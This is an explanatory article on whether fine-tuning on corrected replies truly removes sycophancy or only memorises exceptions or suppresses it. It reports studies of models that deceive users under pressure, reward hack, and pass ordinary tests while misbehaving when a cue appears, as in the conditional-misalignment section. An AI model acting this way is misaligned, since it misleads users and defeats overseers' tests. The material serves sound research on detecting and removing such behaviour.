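# Whether fine-tuning removes a learned behaviour or memorises its rewritten counterexamples

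## What training on rewritten examples is meant to do, and the four results it can have

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished language model, usually on a small set of examples chosen for one purpose. Developers can use it to try to remove an unwanted behaviour, meaning a tendency that the model shows across many inputs. A common example is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim even though it answers the same question correctly when the user offers no opinion. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) provoke sycophancy with prompts in which the user says they like answer A and then asks what 2 + 2 is, where answer A is 5.

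Suppose a developer has collected a thousand replies in which a model went along with a user's mistake. In one, the user wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agreed. The developer corrects each reply (this one now gives Canberra as the capital), pairs it with its original prompt, and trains a small set of added weights on the thousand pairs until the training loss is near zero. The developer wants to know whether the model has stopped agreeing with mistaken users, but can't tell from the training loss.

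For one pair, a prompt x with a rewritten reply y, the loss is

loss(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the reply's tokens (words or parts of words), and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the reply so far. When the loss is near zero, the model gives almost all its probability to the rewritten wording on those thousand prompts. The sum includes no other prompts. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines training as lowering the error on a finite set of examples and learning as lowering the expected error on the whole distribution they come from, and notes that training does not always lead to learning. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on partly wrong labels quickly reached 100% accuracy on the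 training set while their accuracy on test problems was still poor. Test accuracy improved significantly only later, with training accuracy still at 100%.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and rank

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. At each layer the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far, and multiplies it by these matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so the developer ends up with a second model as large as the first. An adapter is a cheaper arrangement: training leaves the original weights frozen and adjusts only a small set of new ones. A widely used kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). For a frozen matrix W with d rows and k columns, it sets

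new weights = W + BA

where B has d rows and only r columns, and A has only r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the developer picks it, typically somewhere between 1 and 64.

Given an input vector z, the frozen part of the layer computes Wz as before. A reduces z to r numbers, and B turns those numbers into a vector that the layer adds to Wz. At rank 1 the adapter can therefore add only multiples of one fixed vector, and the input determines which multiple. At rank 8 it can add any weighted sum of eight fixed vectors. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

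B starts at zero, so the adapter initially changes nothing. The original weights W, which produced the sycophancy, remain intact, and anyone who can detach the adapter can restore the original model at any time by subtracting BA. A claim that the behaviour is gone can therefore only apply to the sum W + BA.

A small adapter may still be large enough to memorise the examples. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports 1.2 million trainable weights at rank 1 on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, 9.2 million at rank 8 and 74 million at rank 64. Even rank 1 gives about 1,200 weights for each of the developer's thousand examples, though how much an adapter can store in practice has to be tested.

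### The four results

After training, the model answers the thousand trained prompts accurately. Four different conditions of the model are compatible with that.

*Removal* means that the behaviour is absent on every kind of unseen input, and that restoring it is no easier than teaching it to a model that never had it. The second condition is hard to test because it requires a comparison with such a model.

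*Stored exceptions* means that the model loses the behaviour on the trained prompts and close copies of them, but keeps it unchanged on other inputs. In effect, the model has learned a list of a thousand questions on which to contradict the user. Gröger and colleagues define memorisation in nearly the same way, calling a capacity memorised if the gain holds only on the items in the training set.

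*Suppression* means the behaviour is absent on unseen inputs, but the model can still produce it and a little training brings it back. In *conditional suppression*, the behaviour is absent in ordinary tests but returns when the prompt contains certain cues, such as a phrase or format that appeared with the old behaviour in earlier training data.

For the developer's model, the Sydney prompt is an example of a trained prompt. A reworded version might be "Australia's capital would be Sydney, I suppose?", and a new prompt might have a user claim that antibiotics cure flu. The retraining is a few steps on replies that agree with mistakes about other subjects.

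| Result | Trained prompt (Sydney) | Reworded prompt | New prompt (antibiotics) | After a little retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Corrects the user | Corrects the user | Corrects the user, in any setting | Agrees no sooner, and on no more subjects, than a model that never had the behaviour |
| Stored exceptions | Corrects the user | Corrects the user if the wording is close; agrees as it moves away | Agrees, as before training | Still agrees on new prompts, where there was nothing to restore; may lose the stored corrections too |
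| Suppression | Corrects the user | Corrects the user | Corrects the user | Soon agrees again, also on subjects outside the retraining set |
| Conditional suppression | Corrects the user; may agree if someone adds the cue | Corrects the user; may agree with the cue | Corrects the user without the cue, agrees with it | Probably agrees again without the cue |

In one experiment in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), training an adapter with correct answers as targets reduced the sycophancy of a small model, SmolLM, from 24% to 1% on a test set of 100 questions. This is evidence against stored exceptions, at least for questions like those in the training set, but the other three results remain possible.

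*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) tested a case close to the developer's. Its two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models could answer correctly, but affirmed the user's error when the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) told them to please the user. Tang and Khanna trained rank-16 adapters on the models' own honest replies, with a short acknowledgement of the pressure added to the reasoning. This reduced deception from over 50% to under 3% on held-out questions, which neither appear in the training set nor derive from a prompt that does. Yet ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive replies could restore most of the behaviour. The same steps were far less effective at teaching it on questions where the model had not been deceptive before. Tang and Khanna call the result shallow removal, but it is suppression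 if removal has to survive relearning.

The clearest evidence for conditional suppression comes from *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated subjects, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 80% ordinary recipes and 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip. Neither experiment rewrote the bad examples, so these figures don't estimate how often the behaviour would return in the developer's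 case. They do show that a model can pass tests on ordinary prompts and still misbehave when one word in the prompt changes.

Real models will not always fit one row of the table. An adapter might stop the agreement on every geography question but not on medical ones. That change is broader than a list of exceptions but well short of removal. "Close copy" is also a matter of degree. In such cases, it is useful to report how far from the trained prompts the change reaches.

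Two surveys classify these results slightly differently. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses "behavioural suppression" for any model that no longer gives the unwanted output under standard prompting, though the knowledge may persist in its weights. This definition is broad enough to include conditional suppression. *SoK* (2025) sorts methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression. The developer with the thousand rewrites intended removal but may have got any of the four results.

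### Untraining, unlearning and a quarrel over the word

Research on making models forget goes under the name of machine unlearning, and Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the name covers two separate problems. Write D for a model's training set, S for the examples that someone wants gone (the "forget set"), and 𝒜(D) for the model that training on D produces. Their two goals are

untraining: get to 𝒜(D ∖ S)

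unlearning: get to 𝒜(D ∖ S_full)

where S_full holds every training example of the behaviour and S is only a sample of it. Untraining undoes the influence of the given examples. It fits a person who wants their own data out of a model. Unlearning has to generalise from the sample to the whole concept, and the yardstick is a model that never met the concept at all.

Perfectly untraining a set of examples, S, can still leave the model with the behaviour they show. Suppose the training data held 50,000 exchanges in which the assistant agreed with a mistaken user, and S contains 1,000 of them. A model retrained without S, which is what perfect untraining would reproduce, still has 49,000 to learn from. It will very likely be sycophantic, quite possibly even on the 1,000 deleted prompts. Triantafillou and colleagues also describe the case in which each example strongly affects the model's answer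 to its own prompt and hardly affects any other answer. Untraining then changes only the answers on S, which is the same pattern that stored exceptions would produce.

The model itself wrote the developer's thousand replies. If none of them was ever in the training set, they have no influence to undo. They are only samples of a tendency, and the developer rewrites them so that the correction also reaches mistakes nobody collected. The aim is therefore unlearning in the second sense, with a new reply replacing the old one. This replacement makes it similar to model editing, where researchers overwrite a fact (so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example) and require the change to hold under other phrasings.

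The definition is hard to apply to sycophancy. Tang and Khanna, citing earlier work, attribute the behaviour to preference training, in which a model learns from judgements of which reply is better. Nobody could list all the judgements that contributed. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that S_full may be impossible to specify in practice, and they exclude general capabilities that can't be traced to a natural subset of examples. The model that never learned to agree with mistakes is therefore mostly hypothetical, so testers need a substitute for it.

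Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "machine unlearning" is overused for language models and should mean only the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, judged by similarity to a model retrained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues call this untraining. Both papers distinguish the same two problems, but they reserve the name "unlearning" for opposite ones. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, the developer with the thousand rewrites is doing alignment or editing, because a policy about what the model should say, rather than a dataset, defines the goal.

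They argue mostly from how forgetting is measured. Many benchmarks count a model as having forgotten when it fails to produce the reference answer, so a model that refuses every question passes, even though it behaves nothing like a retrained one. In reply to objections, they agree that not answering is often enough if the only aim is to control outputs, but say it falls short if the influence has to stay gone after further training. They say that keeping the broad word "unlearning" and adding qualifiers ("data unlearning", "behaviour unlearning") could work if each qualifier came with a stated guarantee and a baseline. They also agree that retraining a large model is often infeasible, but see that as a reason to name a proxy or claim less.

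Yoon and colleagues have the stronger argument about the label for sycophancy, since the developer has no dataset to delete. Their emphasis on policy is also useful, because someone has to decide what counts as agreeing with a mistake before anyone can say that it has stopped. For example, it is unclear whether a reply counts if it flatters the user and corrects them in its last line. The distinction of scope drawn by Triantafillou and colleagues still holds, though, and it changes how to interpret results. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that on TOFU, a benchmark with a defined forget set, most methods barely altered the model's internal structure. The paper notes that this might be correct untraining or a failure to remove the concept, and that only the model's behaviour can show which.

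### Memorised wording and a lost behaviour can go together

A model can memorise the rewritten replies and also lose the behaviour, so proof of one does not disprove the other. The near-zero loss means that the model predicts the exact wording of the rewritten replies with near certainty. There are many accurate ways to tell a user that the capital is Canberra, so the model could predict one wording this confidently only if it had memorised some of that reply or would have written it anyway. The developer's model has therefore probably memorised much of the wording, whichever of the four results it shows.

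Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, deliberately produced such a mixture. They trained small models from scratch on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. The models memorised nearly all the wrong answers, but they also learned ordinary addition from the other 95% of the data and solved nearly all new sums correctly. The developer's model could likewise memorise the thousand replies and either keep its old habit of agreeing or learn a new habit of correcting. Testing whether it can recite those replies would give the same result either way. To tell which habit it has, the developer has to see how it answers mistaken users whose questions were not among the thousand.

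## Why training might change the behaviour in general, and why it might store exceptions

The training loss can't distinguish between a general habit of correcting users and a memorised list of a thousand corrections, so any preference for one must come from how training reaches a solution and from what the model has already learned. There are serious arguments for both outcomes.

### Many examples pushing the same way

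Training moves the weights in small steps. Each example has a gradient, which records how its loss would change with each weight, and a step moves the weights against the sum of these gradients. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, works through the case of two examples, a and b. Suppose there are two equally good ways to fit each of them better, one peculiar to that example and one common to both. The summed gradient is then

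g = g_a + 2g_ab + g_b

where g_a and g_b are the private parts and g_ab is the common part. The common part counts twice, so the weights behind it change faster. With a thousand examples it would count a thousand times, against once for each private part. The Sydney prompt has features of its own, such as Australia and capital cities, but it shares with the other 999 a user who asserts something false and a reply that doesn't go along. A step that strengthens the link between those two lowers the loss on every example at once.

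The argument also implies that data with a common pattern should be quicker to fit. To a first approximation, one training step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared length of the summed gradient. For k examples whose gradients have equal length, this squared length grows with k if the gradients are unrelated and with k² if they coincide. Chatterjee tested the prediction on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, by shuffling the labels of none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of them. A small network reached 100% training accuracy on all five versions, but it took longer when more labels were shuffled, and in the partly shuffled sets it learned the correctly labelled digits first. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) describes later work by Zielinski and colleagues, whose optimisers suppress gradient directions that few examples share.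 These optimisers greatly reduced the gap between training and test accuracy, even with heavy label noise.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) objects that this reasoning holds only at the very beginning of training, while the network still gets most examples wrong. After that, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. Chatterjee found something similar when a quarter or half of the labels were shuffled. The correctly labelled digits accounted for most of the early fall in loss, and the mislabelled ones accounted for most of the later fall, once the network had fitted the rest. A developer who trains until the loss is near zero goes well into that later phase. Early in training, the model could plausibly learn a general habit of correcting, and then spend the remaining steps memorising the wording.

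The argument also assumes that the gradients of different examples share a common direction. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), a fuller statement of the same theory, allows for datasets in which these gradients do not reinforce one another, and predicts poor generalisation when a network fits examples case by case. The model may represent agreement about capitals and agreement about medicine quite differently, even though a person reading the thousand rewrites would see the same habit corrected in each. The gradients would then have less in common.

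### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that language models have such shared features comes from experiments that teach bad behaviour instead of removing it. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, also appears after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. In work from 2025 and 2026, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model learns only to give bad financial advice. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, as judged by efficiency (roughly, how much a weight change of a given size lowers the loss) and stability (how well the solution survives disturbance).

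Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping that a run would reach a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank as they evaluated on more data. They tested only one model and one dataset, and varying the schedule is a fairly weak way to search. They also found that training moved the model's internal activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. The shifts were more alike where the two sets of prompts had overlapped more before training, at least when measured at the last token of the prompt.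 This is roughly what would be expected if the change acted through shared features.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a candidate for the shared feature, a small set of directions that exist before fine-tuning and are common to four unrelated training domains. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment, up to 45.4% at the highest strength. But removing them from the weight gradients had almost no effect, leaving misalignment at 26.6%. The shared feature appears to matter a great deal, but it is too simple to say that its part of the gradient outgrows the others.

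In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) ran a related test by training a 7-billion-parameter model on "evil" replies. They measured a trait direction, the difference between the model's average activations on replies with the trait and replies without it. Deleting the part of the activation gradient along this direction barely reduced the trait (from 90.0 to 89.6 on a 100-point scale), but forcing that part to point the other way almost eliminated it (0.5). They also measured the gradient before training for several traits and models. It pushed towards the trait in every case except sycophancy, where it pointed very slightly away, yet training on sycophantic replies still made the model strongly sycophantic. A push along one average direction therefore does not explain how the model learns sycophancy, the behaviour in the developer's case.

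All of this concerns a model acquiring a trait, whereas the developer wants the model to lose one. Even if training can instil a trait broadly, it may not remove one as broadly.

### Surprise as pressure for a general change

Another reason to expect a general change is that habits learned in fine-tuning can spread to unrelated prompts unless the training examples explicitly ask for them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. The model then used both on unrelated prompts. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and left it out at test time, the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often wrote in capitals.

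Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising. A model that has just been told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish replies a high probability, so training has less loss to remove and puts less pressure on the model to change how it answers without the instruction. The meaning of the instruction matters. With insecure code, a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors reduced broad misalignment, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

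Grant and colleagues confirmed the first step of this account. Inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on "evil" training replies from 3.703 to 3.358, while neutral prompts raised it slightly. It is less clear how the lower loss protects the model, since deleting the gradient along the trait direction left the protection intact. A rival explanation is that the model ties the behaviour to the prompt and drops it when the prompt is absent. Random and neutral prompts gave almost no protection, so an arbitrary prompt isn't enough. But the model does tie the behaviour to the prompt to some extent, because most of the remaining "evil" expression disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites a finding by Riché and Warncke that fixed training prompts can make traits depend on features of the prompt. *Hidden-State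 Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) concludes that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default without making it inaccessible.

The surprise account is mildly encouraging for the developer. A sycophantic model would have told the user that Sydney is the capital, so a reply that gives Canberra is surprising and should push the model towards a general change. If the prompt had asked the model to check every fact, the same reply would be less surprising and would push it less. However, Tan and colleagues studied models learning traits they did not start with, so their evidence does not cover removing a trait the model already has.

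### Why storing single cases can be the right solution

A large network can store a thousand exceptions. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, points to networks that reached over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large image collection, after researchers had assigned the labels at random. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could only have memorised them.

Feldman's main argument is that storing single cases can also be necessary for accuracy on new data. Real data contains a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species close up, in foliage or against the sky, and some combinations of species and view will appear only once in a training set of n examples. Such a photograph may belong to a kind with a frequency of about 1/n, which is likely to appear again, or to one so rare that it never will.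 A learner can't tell which from one example. If it also can't infer the label from the other data, it has to memorise both sorts of example to be accurate on the kinds that reappear.

In the simplest version of his model, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ best achievable error + τ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a kind of example, given that it appeared exactly once. He works out a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 samples, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples then appear only once, and each one left unfitted costs about 0.47/n in accuracy. With ten classes, a learner that didn't fit them would make about 7 percentage points more errors than the best learner, whose error is about 15%.

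A learner doesn't need to memorise an example that belongs to a kind with many other members, because it can infer the answer from those. Whether the model needs to memorise the rewrites therefore depends on whether it treats them as a thousand members of one kind or as a thousand rare kinds. If it treats the Sydney correction as a lone exception to a well-supported habit of agreeing, storing it separately is a reasonable way to fit the data. Feldman also assumes that fitting one example changes the answers to others of the same kind. A stored exception would therefore cover close rewordings of its prompt, which makes it easy to mistake for a broader change.

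The theory shows under what conditions a good learner has to memorise when classifying data from a fixed distribution. It does not show whether fine-tuning a language model on corrections creates those conditions.

### A small linear model

A linear model makes the competition between the two solutions concrete. It is only an illustration and is not evidence about language models.

Suppose every input on which the behaviour could appear has one feature of size a that all these inputs share and one feature of size b that no other input has. The output is the change in behaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 means the model has fully switched from agreeing to correcting. The training set contains n rewritten examples with target 1 and m examples that still show the behaviour, with target 0. Each feature has a weight that starts at zero.

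When there are more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. The model takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. This is a natural choice because gradient descent starting from zero weights leads a linear model to that solution, as Cheng and Lippl (2026) point out in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. They add that fine-tuning often changes weights very little, which is one reason to think such linear models might describe fine-tuning.

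Write h for the contribution of the shared feature to the output. A new input has a private feature that training never touched, so its output is exactly h. The weight on the shared feature is h/a. On a rewritten example the private feature has to supply the remaining 1 − h, which takes a weight of (1 − h)/b. On an example that still shows the behaviour it has to cancel h, which takes a weight of −h/b. The sum of squared weights is

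h²/a² + n(1 − h)²/b² + m·h²/b²

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives

h/a² + (n + m)h/b² = n/b²

and therefore

h = n·a² / (b² + (n + m)·a²)

| Shared feature, a | Private feature, b | Rewritten, n | Still showing the behaviour, m | Change on a new input, h | Stored separately for each rewrite, 1 − h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
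| 0.1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 900 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The training loss is zero in every row. In the first row, the shared feature is strong and the change carries over almost completely to new inputs. In the next two rows, the shared feature is weak, and ten examples produce mostly exceptions while a thousand produce mostly a general change. With m = 0, the halfway point between these outcomes is n = b²/a², which is 100 examples for these sizes.

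The last row has as many rewritten examples as the first and the same strong shared feature, but the developer has also trained on 900 replies that still agree with the user. The general change almost vanishes. As the dataset grows, h approaches n/(n + m), the fraction of the examples that the developer rewrote. When most of the training examples still show the behaviour, a model that learns the rewritten ones as exceptions has learned the data correctly. Leaving out those 900 replies would restore h to 0.99. Ordinary conversations in which the user makes no mistake don't weaken the general change, because they lack the shared feature.

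The change can also come to depend on a cue. Suppose all 100 rewritten prompts also contain a cue, such as a particular opening phrase, as a second shared feature of size 1, and the other 900 prompts don't. The same calculation gives a change of 0.99 on new inputs with the cue and 0.001 on new inputs without it. Even with m = 0, the change without the cue is only about 0.50, because each of the two shared features produces about half of the full change.

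The linear model's features are fixed in advance, whereas a network can change its own. The linear model also fails to reproduce the result of the persona-subspace experiment. In a linear model, removing the shared feature from the inputs during training has exactly the same effect as removing it from the gradients. In the language model, the first prevented broad misalignment and the second had no effect. The formula is therefore better for judging the direction of the data's effect than for predicting its size.

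### Learning a rule together with its exceptions

Cheng and Lippl analyse a richer task in which a model has to learn a rule and an exception together. Nine items are ranked, and the training data gives the result for each pair of neighbours: item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on. In one extra training pair, item 6 beats item 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, like rock, paper and scissors, that no ranking can represent. Ideally the model would memorise the loop and still rank the items on either side of it, so that item 3 beats item 7.

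Their model has features for single items and features for specific pairs. The item features produce a ranking, which gives item j a rank r_j. For item j against item k, the model's score is

new pair: r_j − r_k

trained pair: μ·y + (1 − μ)(r_j − r_k)

where a positive score means that j wins, y is the trained answer (1 or −1) and μ is the share that the model stores for that particular pair. The share depends on how strongly the representation encodes specific pairs and on how heavily training penalises large weights. With item features alone, the model generalises but can't store the exception. If it has only pair features, it becomes a lookup table and can't generalise at all. A mixture can do both, much as the shared and private features do in the linear model above.

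The theory also shows that a stored exception can damage answers to questions outside the training data. To accommodate the loop, the model distorts the ranking, lowering the items before the loop and raising those after it. If the distortion is large enough, the model wrongly predicts that item 7 beats item 3. In this case, penalising large weights to discourage memorisation makes this error more likely and can also spoil the answers within the loop. Without the exception, the theoretical model makes systematic mistakes of this kind only if it is a pure lookup table.

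Cheng and Lippl tested the predictions by fine-tuning four language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to predict which of two sports teams, or two poker hands, would win. They used 100 random orderings for each set of teams and 50 for each version of the poker task. The models generally ranked new pairs on the same side of the loop better than chance. Accuracy on pairs within the loop and across it was much less consistent, and some models were systematically wrong, scoring below 50%. Adding ordinary items hurt performance more than lengthening the loop, as the theory predicted.

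Training a model on 100 corrected replies and 900 sycophantic ones gives it a similar task, with agreement as the rule and the corrections as exceptions. If the comparison holds, the model may still agree with users on new prompts, and may also give odd answers to some prompts whose replies nobody corrected.

Cheng and Lippl tested LoRA adapters at ranks from 4 to 64 and found that rank had no consistent effect. Accuracy on the loop, which requires memorisation, was often better at lower ranks, although a low rank might be expected to work like a penalty on large weights and leave less room for exceptions. LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning overall, but they didn't tune the settings and trained the adapters for 10 passes through the data, against 100 for full fine-tuning. They conclude that their theory does not explain the role of rank. A small adapter is therefore not a dependable way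 to make a model learn the general correction.

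## Preparing the rewritten examples so that the two can be told apart

A low rank won't reliably push a model towards the general correction, but the developer also chooses the training data, which limits what any later test can show. If most test questions are rewordings of training questions, a model that has stored a thousand exceptions may well pass.

### What earlier work on rewritten data found

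Researchers rewrote training examples for other purposes before they did so to study sycophancy. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that negative reviews became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. They hoped that classifiers trained on the edits would stop relying on incidental clues such as a film's genre. A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. When trained only on edited reviews, it classified 89.1% of edited reviews correctly, but only 62.5% of originals. When trained on both, it classified 81.7% of originals and 92.0% of edited reviews correctly.

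Later results with such data were mixed. Joshi and He (2021) blamed a lack of variety in the edits in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their main task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained a language model on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. When every edit inserted words, the model scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that changed a negation, where a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69.3%. Using more types of edit, with the total kept at 1,400 examples, raised accuracy on a different dataset. Adding more edited examples helped less, and beyond about 2,000 the ordinary data did better.

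The edits also strengthened a misleading clue. Sentences containing "no" or "not" were already mostly contradictions, and editing increased that proportion. Models trained on the edited data then did worse on negated sentences that weren't contradictions. A developer who opens every corrected reply with "Actually" would create a similar clue. Looser rewriting may help. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) found in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that larger, more varied machine-written edits sometimes worked better than minimal human ones. All these experiments edited a classifier's inputs, whereas the developer edits a chatbot's replies, so the lesson about variety applies only by analogy.

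Wei, Huang and colleagues studied a case much closer to the developer's in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They generated prompts in which an invented professor agreed or disagreed with a claim, and based the target answer on whether the claim was true. After this training, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer. The larger models also stopped endorsing false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, although the generated data contained no mathematics. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up endorsing all of them. Every test sum was false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test agreement with correct sums.

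Follow-up results vary widely. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* repeated the method with a LoRA adapter, using 800 questions with and without a user's opinion. Sycophancy also fell to 2% under a second prompt format that the adapter had not seen in training. Tuning only 32 of the model's attention heads worked nearly as well under the training format, but accuracy dropped by 12 to 15 percentage points under the other format. These results come from single runs. *BrokenMath* (2025), which tests whether models try to prove false theorems, found that similar training reduced sycophancy only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Perhaps the model often couldn't tell that a theorem was false, so learning to disagree would not have helped it much.

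### Choosing and splitting the prompts

Before rewriting anything, the developer should check that the model shows the behaviour on each prompt. For sycophancy, this means asking each question with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and keeping the prompt only if the model answers correctly without the opinion and agrees with the mistake when it is included. Irpan and colleagues filtered jailbreaks in an equivalent way. Jailbreaks are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals, and they kept requests that the model refused when worded plainly but answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples.

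Wei and colleagues filtered the examples only by checking that the model knew the answer when the user gave no opinion. A 62-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on the false sums with this filter, but behaved erratically without it. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, it can't tell when to contradict the user, so it can only guess or memorise the answer.

Checking that the model agrees with the user's mistake before training is just as useful. If the model already corrects the user, the rewritten reply teaches it little, and its existing behaviour will look like an effect of training in a later test. This check rules out some prompts, so at a sycophancy rate of 24%, the developer needs about 8,300 candidates to find 2,000 usable ones.

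One reply per prompt isn't enough to judge by. If the model agrees with a certain mistake half the time, a single trial has an even chance of selecting that prompt, and on a retest the model will correct the user half the time without any training. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used ten trials per item and stance, and repeated the items under neutral and expert framings to see whether its classification depended on the original "casual friend" wording. After selecting the prompts, the developer should also measure the untrained model again on new replies to them and use that rate as the baseline.

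The next step is to group all prompts derived from the same source question and assign each group entirely to training or testing. Every version of the Sydney question then falls on the same side. If individual prompts were instead split at random, with five wordings per question and a fifth of the prompts held back for testing, a test prompt would have only about a 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, chance of having none of its other four wordings in training. On average, fewer than one in 400 test prompts would avoid this overlap. The overlap can inflate scores, because a model may depend on familiar wording. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two 7-billion-parameter models lost accuracy on paraphrased versions of benchmark questions.

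Splitting by group prevents this overlap but still leaves the training and test questions fairly similar. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a model on close variants of half the items in each of three benchmarks. Accuracy usually rose nearly as much on the other half, but for two of the benchmarks it did not rise on a separate test of similar skills. Improvements can also depend on the prompt template. Wei and colleagues used one template for all their training prompts and saw the largest improvements on the tests that resembled it. The developer should therefore keep some subjects and prompt formats out of training.

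### Choosing the quantity, the replies and the number of passes

There is no established number of examples to rewrite. Joshi and He's results suggest covering more kinds of mistake, such as wrong dates, bad medical advice and faulty arithmetic, before collecting more examples of one kind. Leaving replies that still show the behaviour out of the main training set is safer, because in the linear model above, including them shrinks the general change towards the rewritten share of the data.

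Wei and colleagues mixed their generated data with ordinary instruction data, and 16% generated data was enough to change the larger models' answers to the false sums considerably. On questions of opinion, larger shares of generated data almost always reduced sycophancy further. The researchers recommend a large share of generated data with a small amount of ordinary instruction data. Some training prompts should also have a user who is right and a reply that agrees, so that the model can't fit the data by always contradicting the user.

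The rewritten replies can come from the model itself, a stronger model or an answer key. Irpan and colleagues ask the model the question without the user's opinion, then use its reply as the training target for the prompt that includes the opinion. This makes the two results easier to tell apart because the model already assigns a high probability to its own wording, so more of the training loss comes from the changed behaviour and less from an unfamiliar style. In their sycophancy experiments, replies from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worse results than the model's own replies in almost every comparison. The jailbreak results were mixed, and the older replies in those experiments came from a more recent model than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

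However, replies the model writes itself can still show the behaviour. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that training models towards consistency reliably reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but consistently increased sycophancy. It suggests that a sycophantic model gives sycophantic answers so consistently that selecting for consistency preserves them. The developer therefore has to check each neutral reply against the facts. A stronger model can supply corrections where the developer's model fails, but its style will differ from that of the developer's model. An answer key gives short, reliable targets with little wording to memorise, but it may teach the model a format rather than a way of handling mistaken users.

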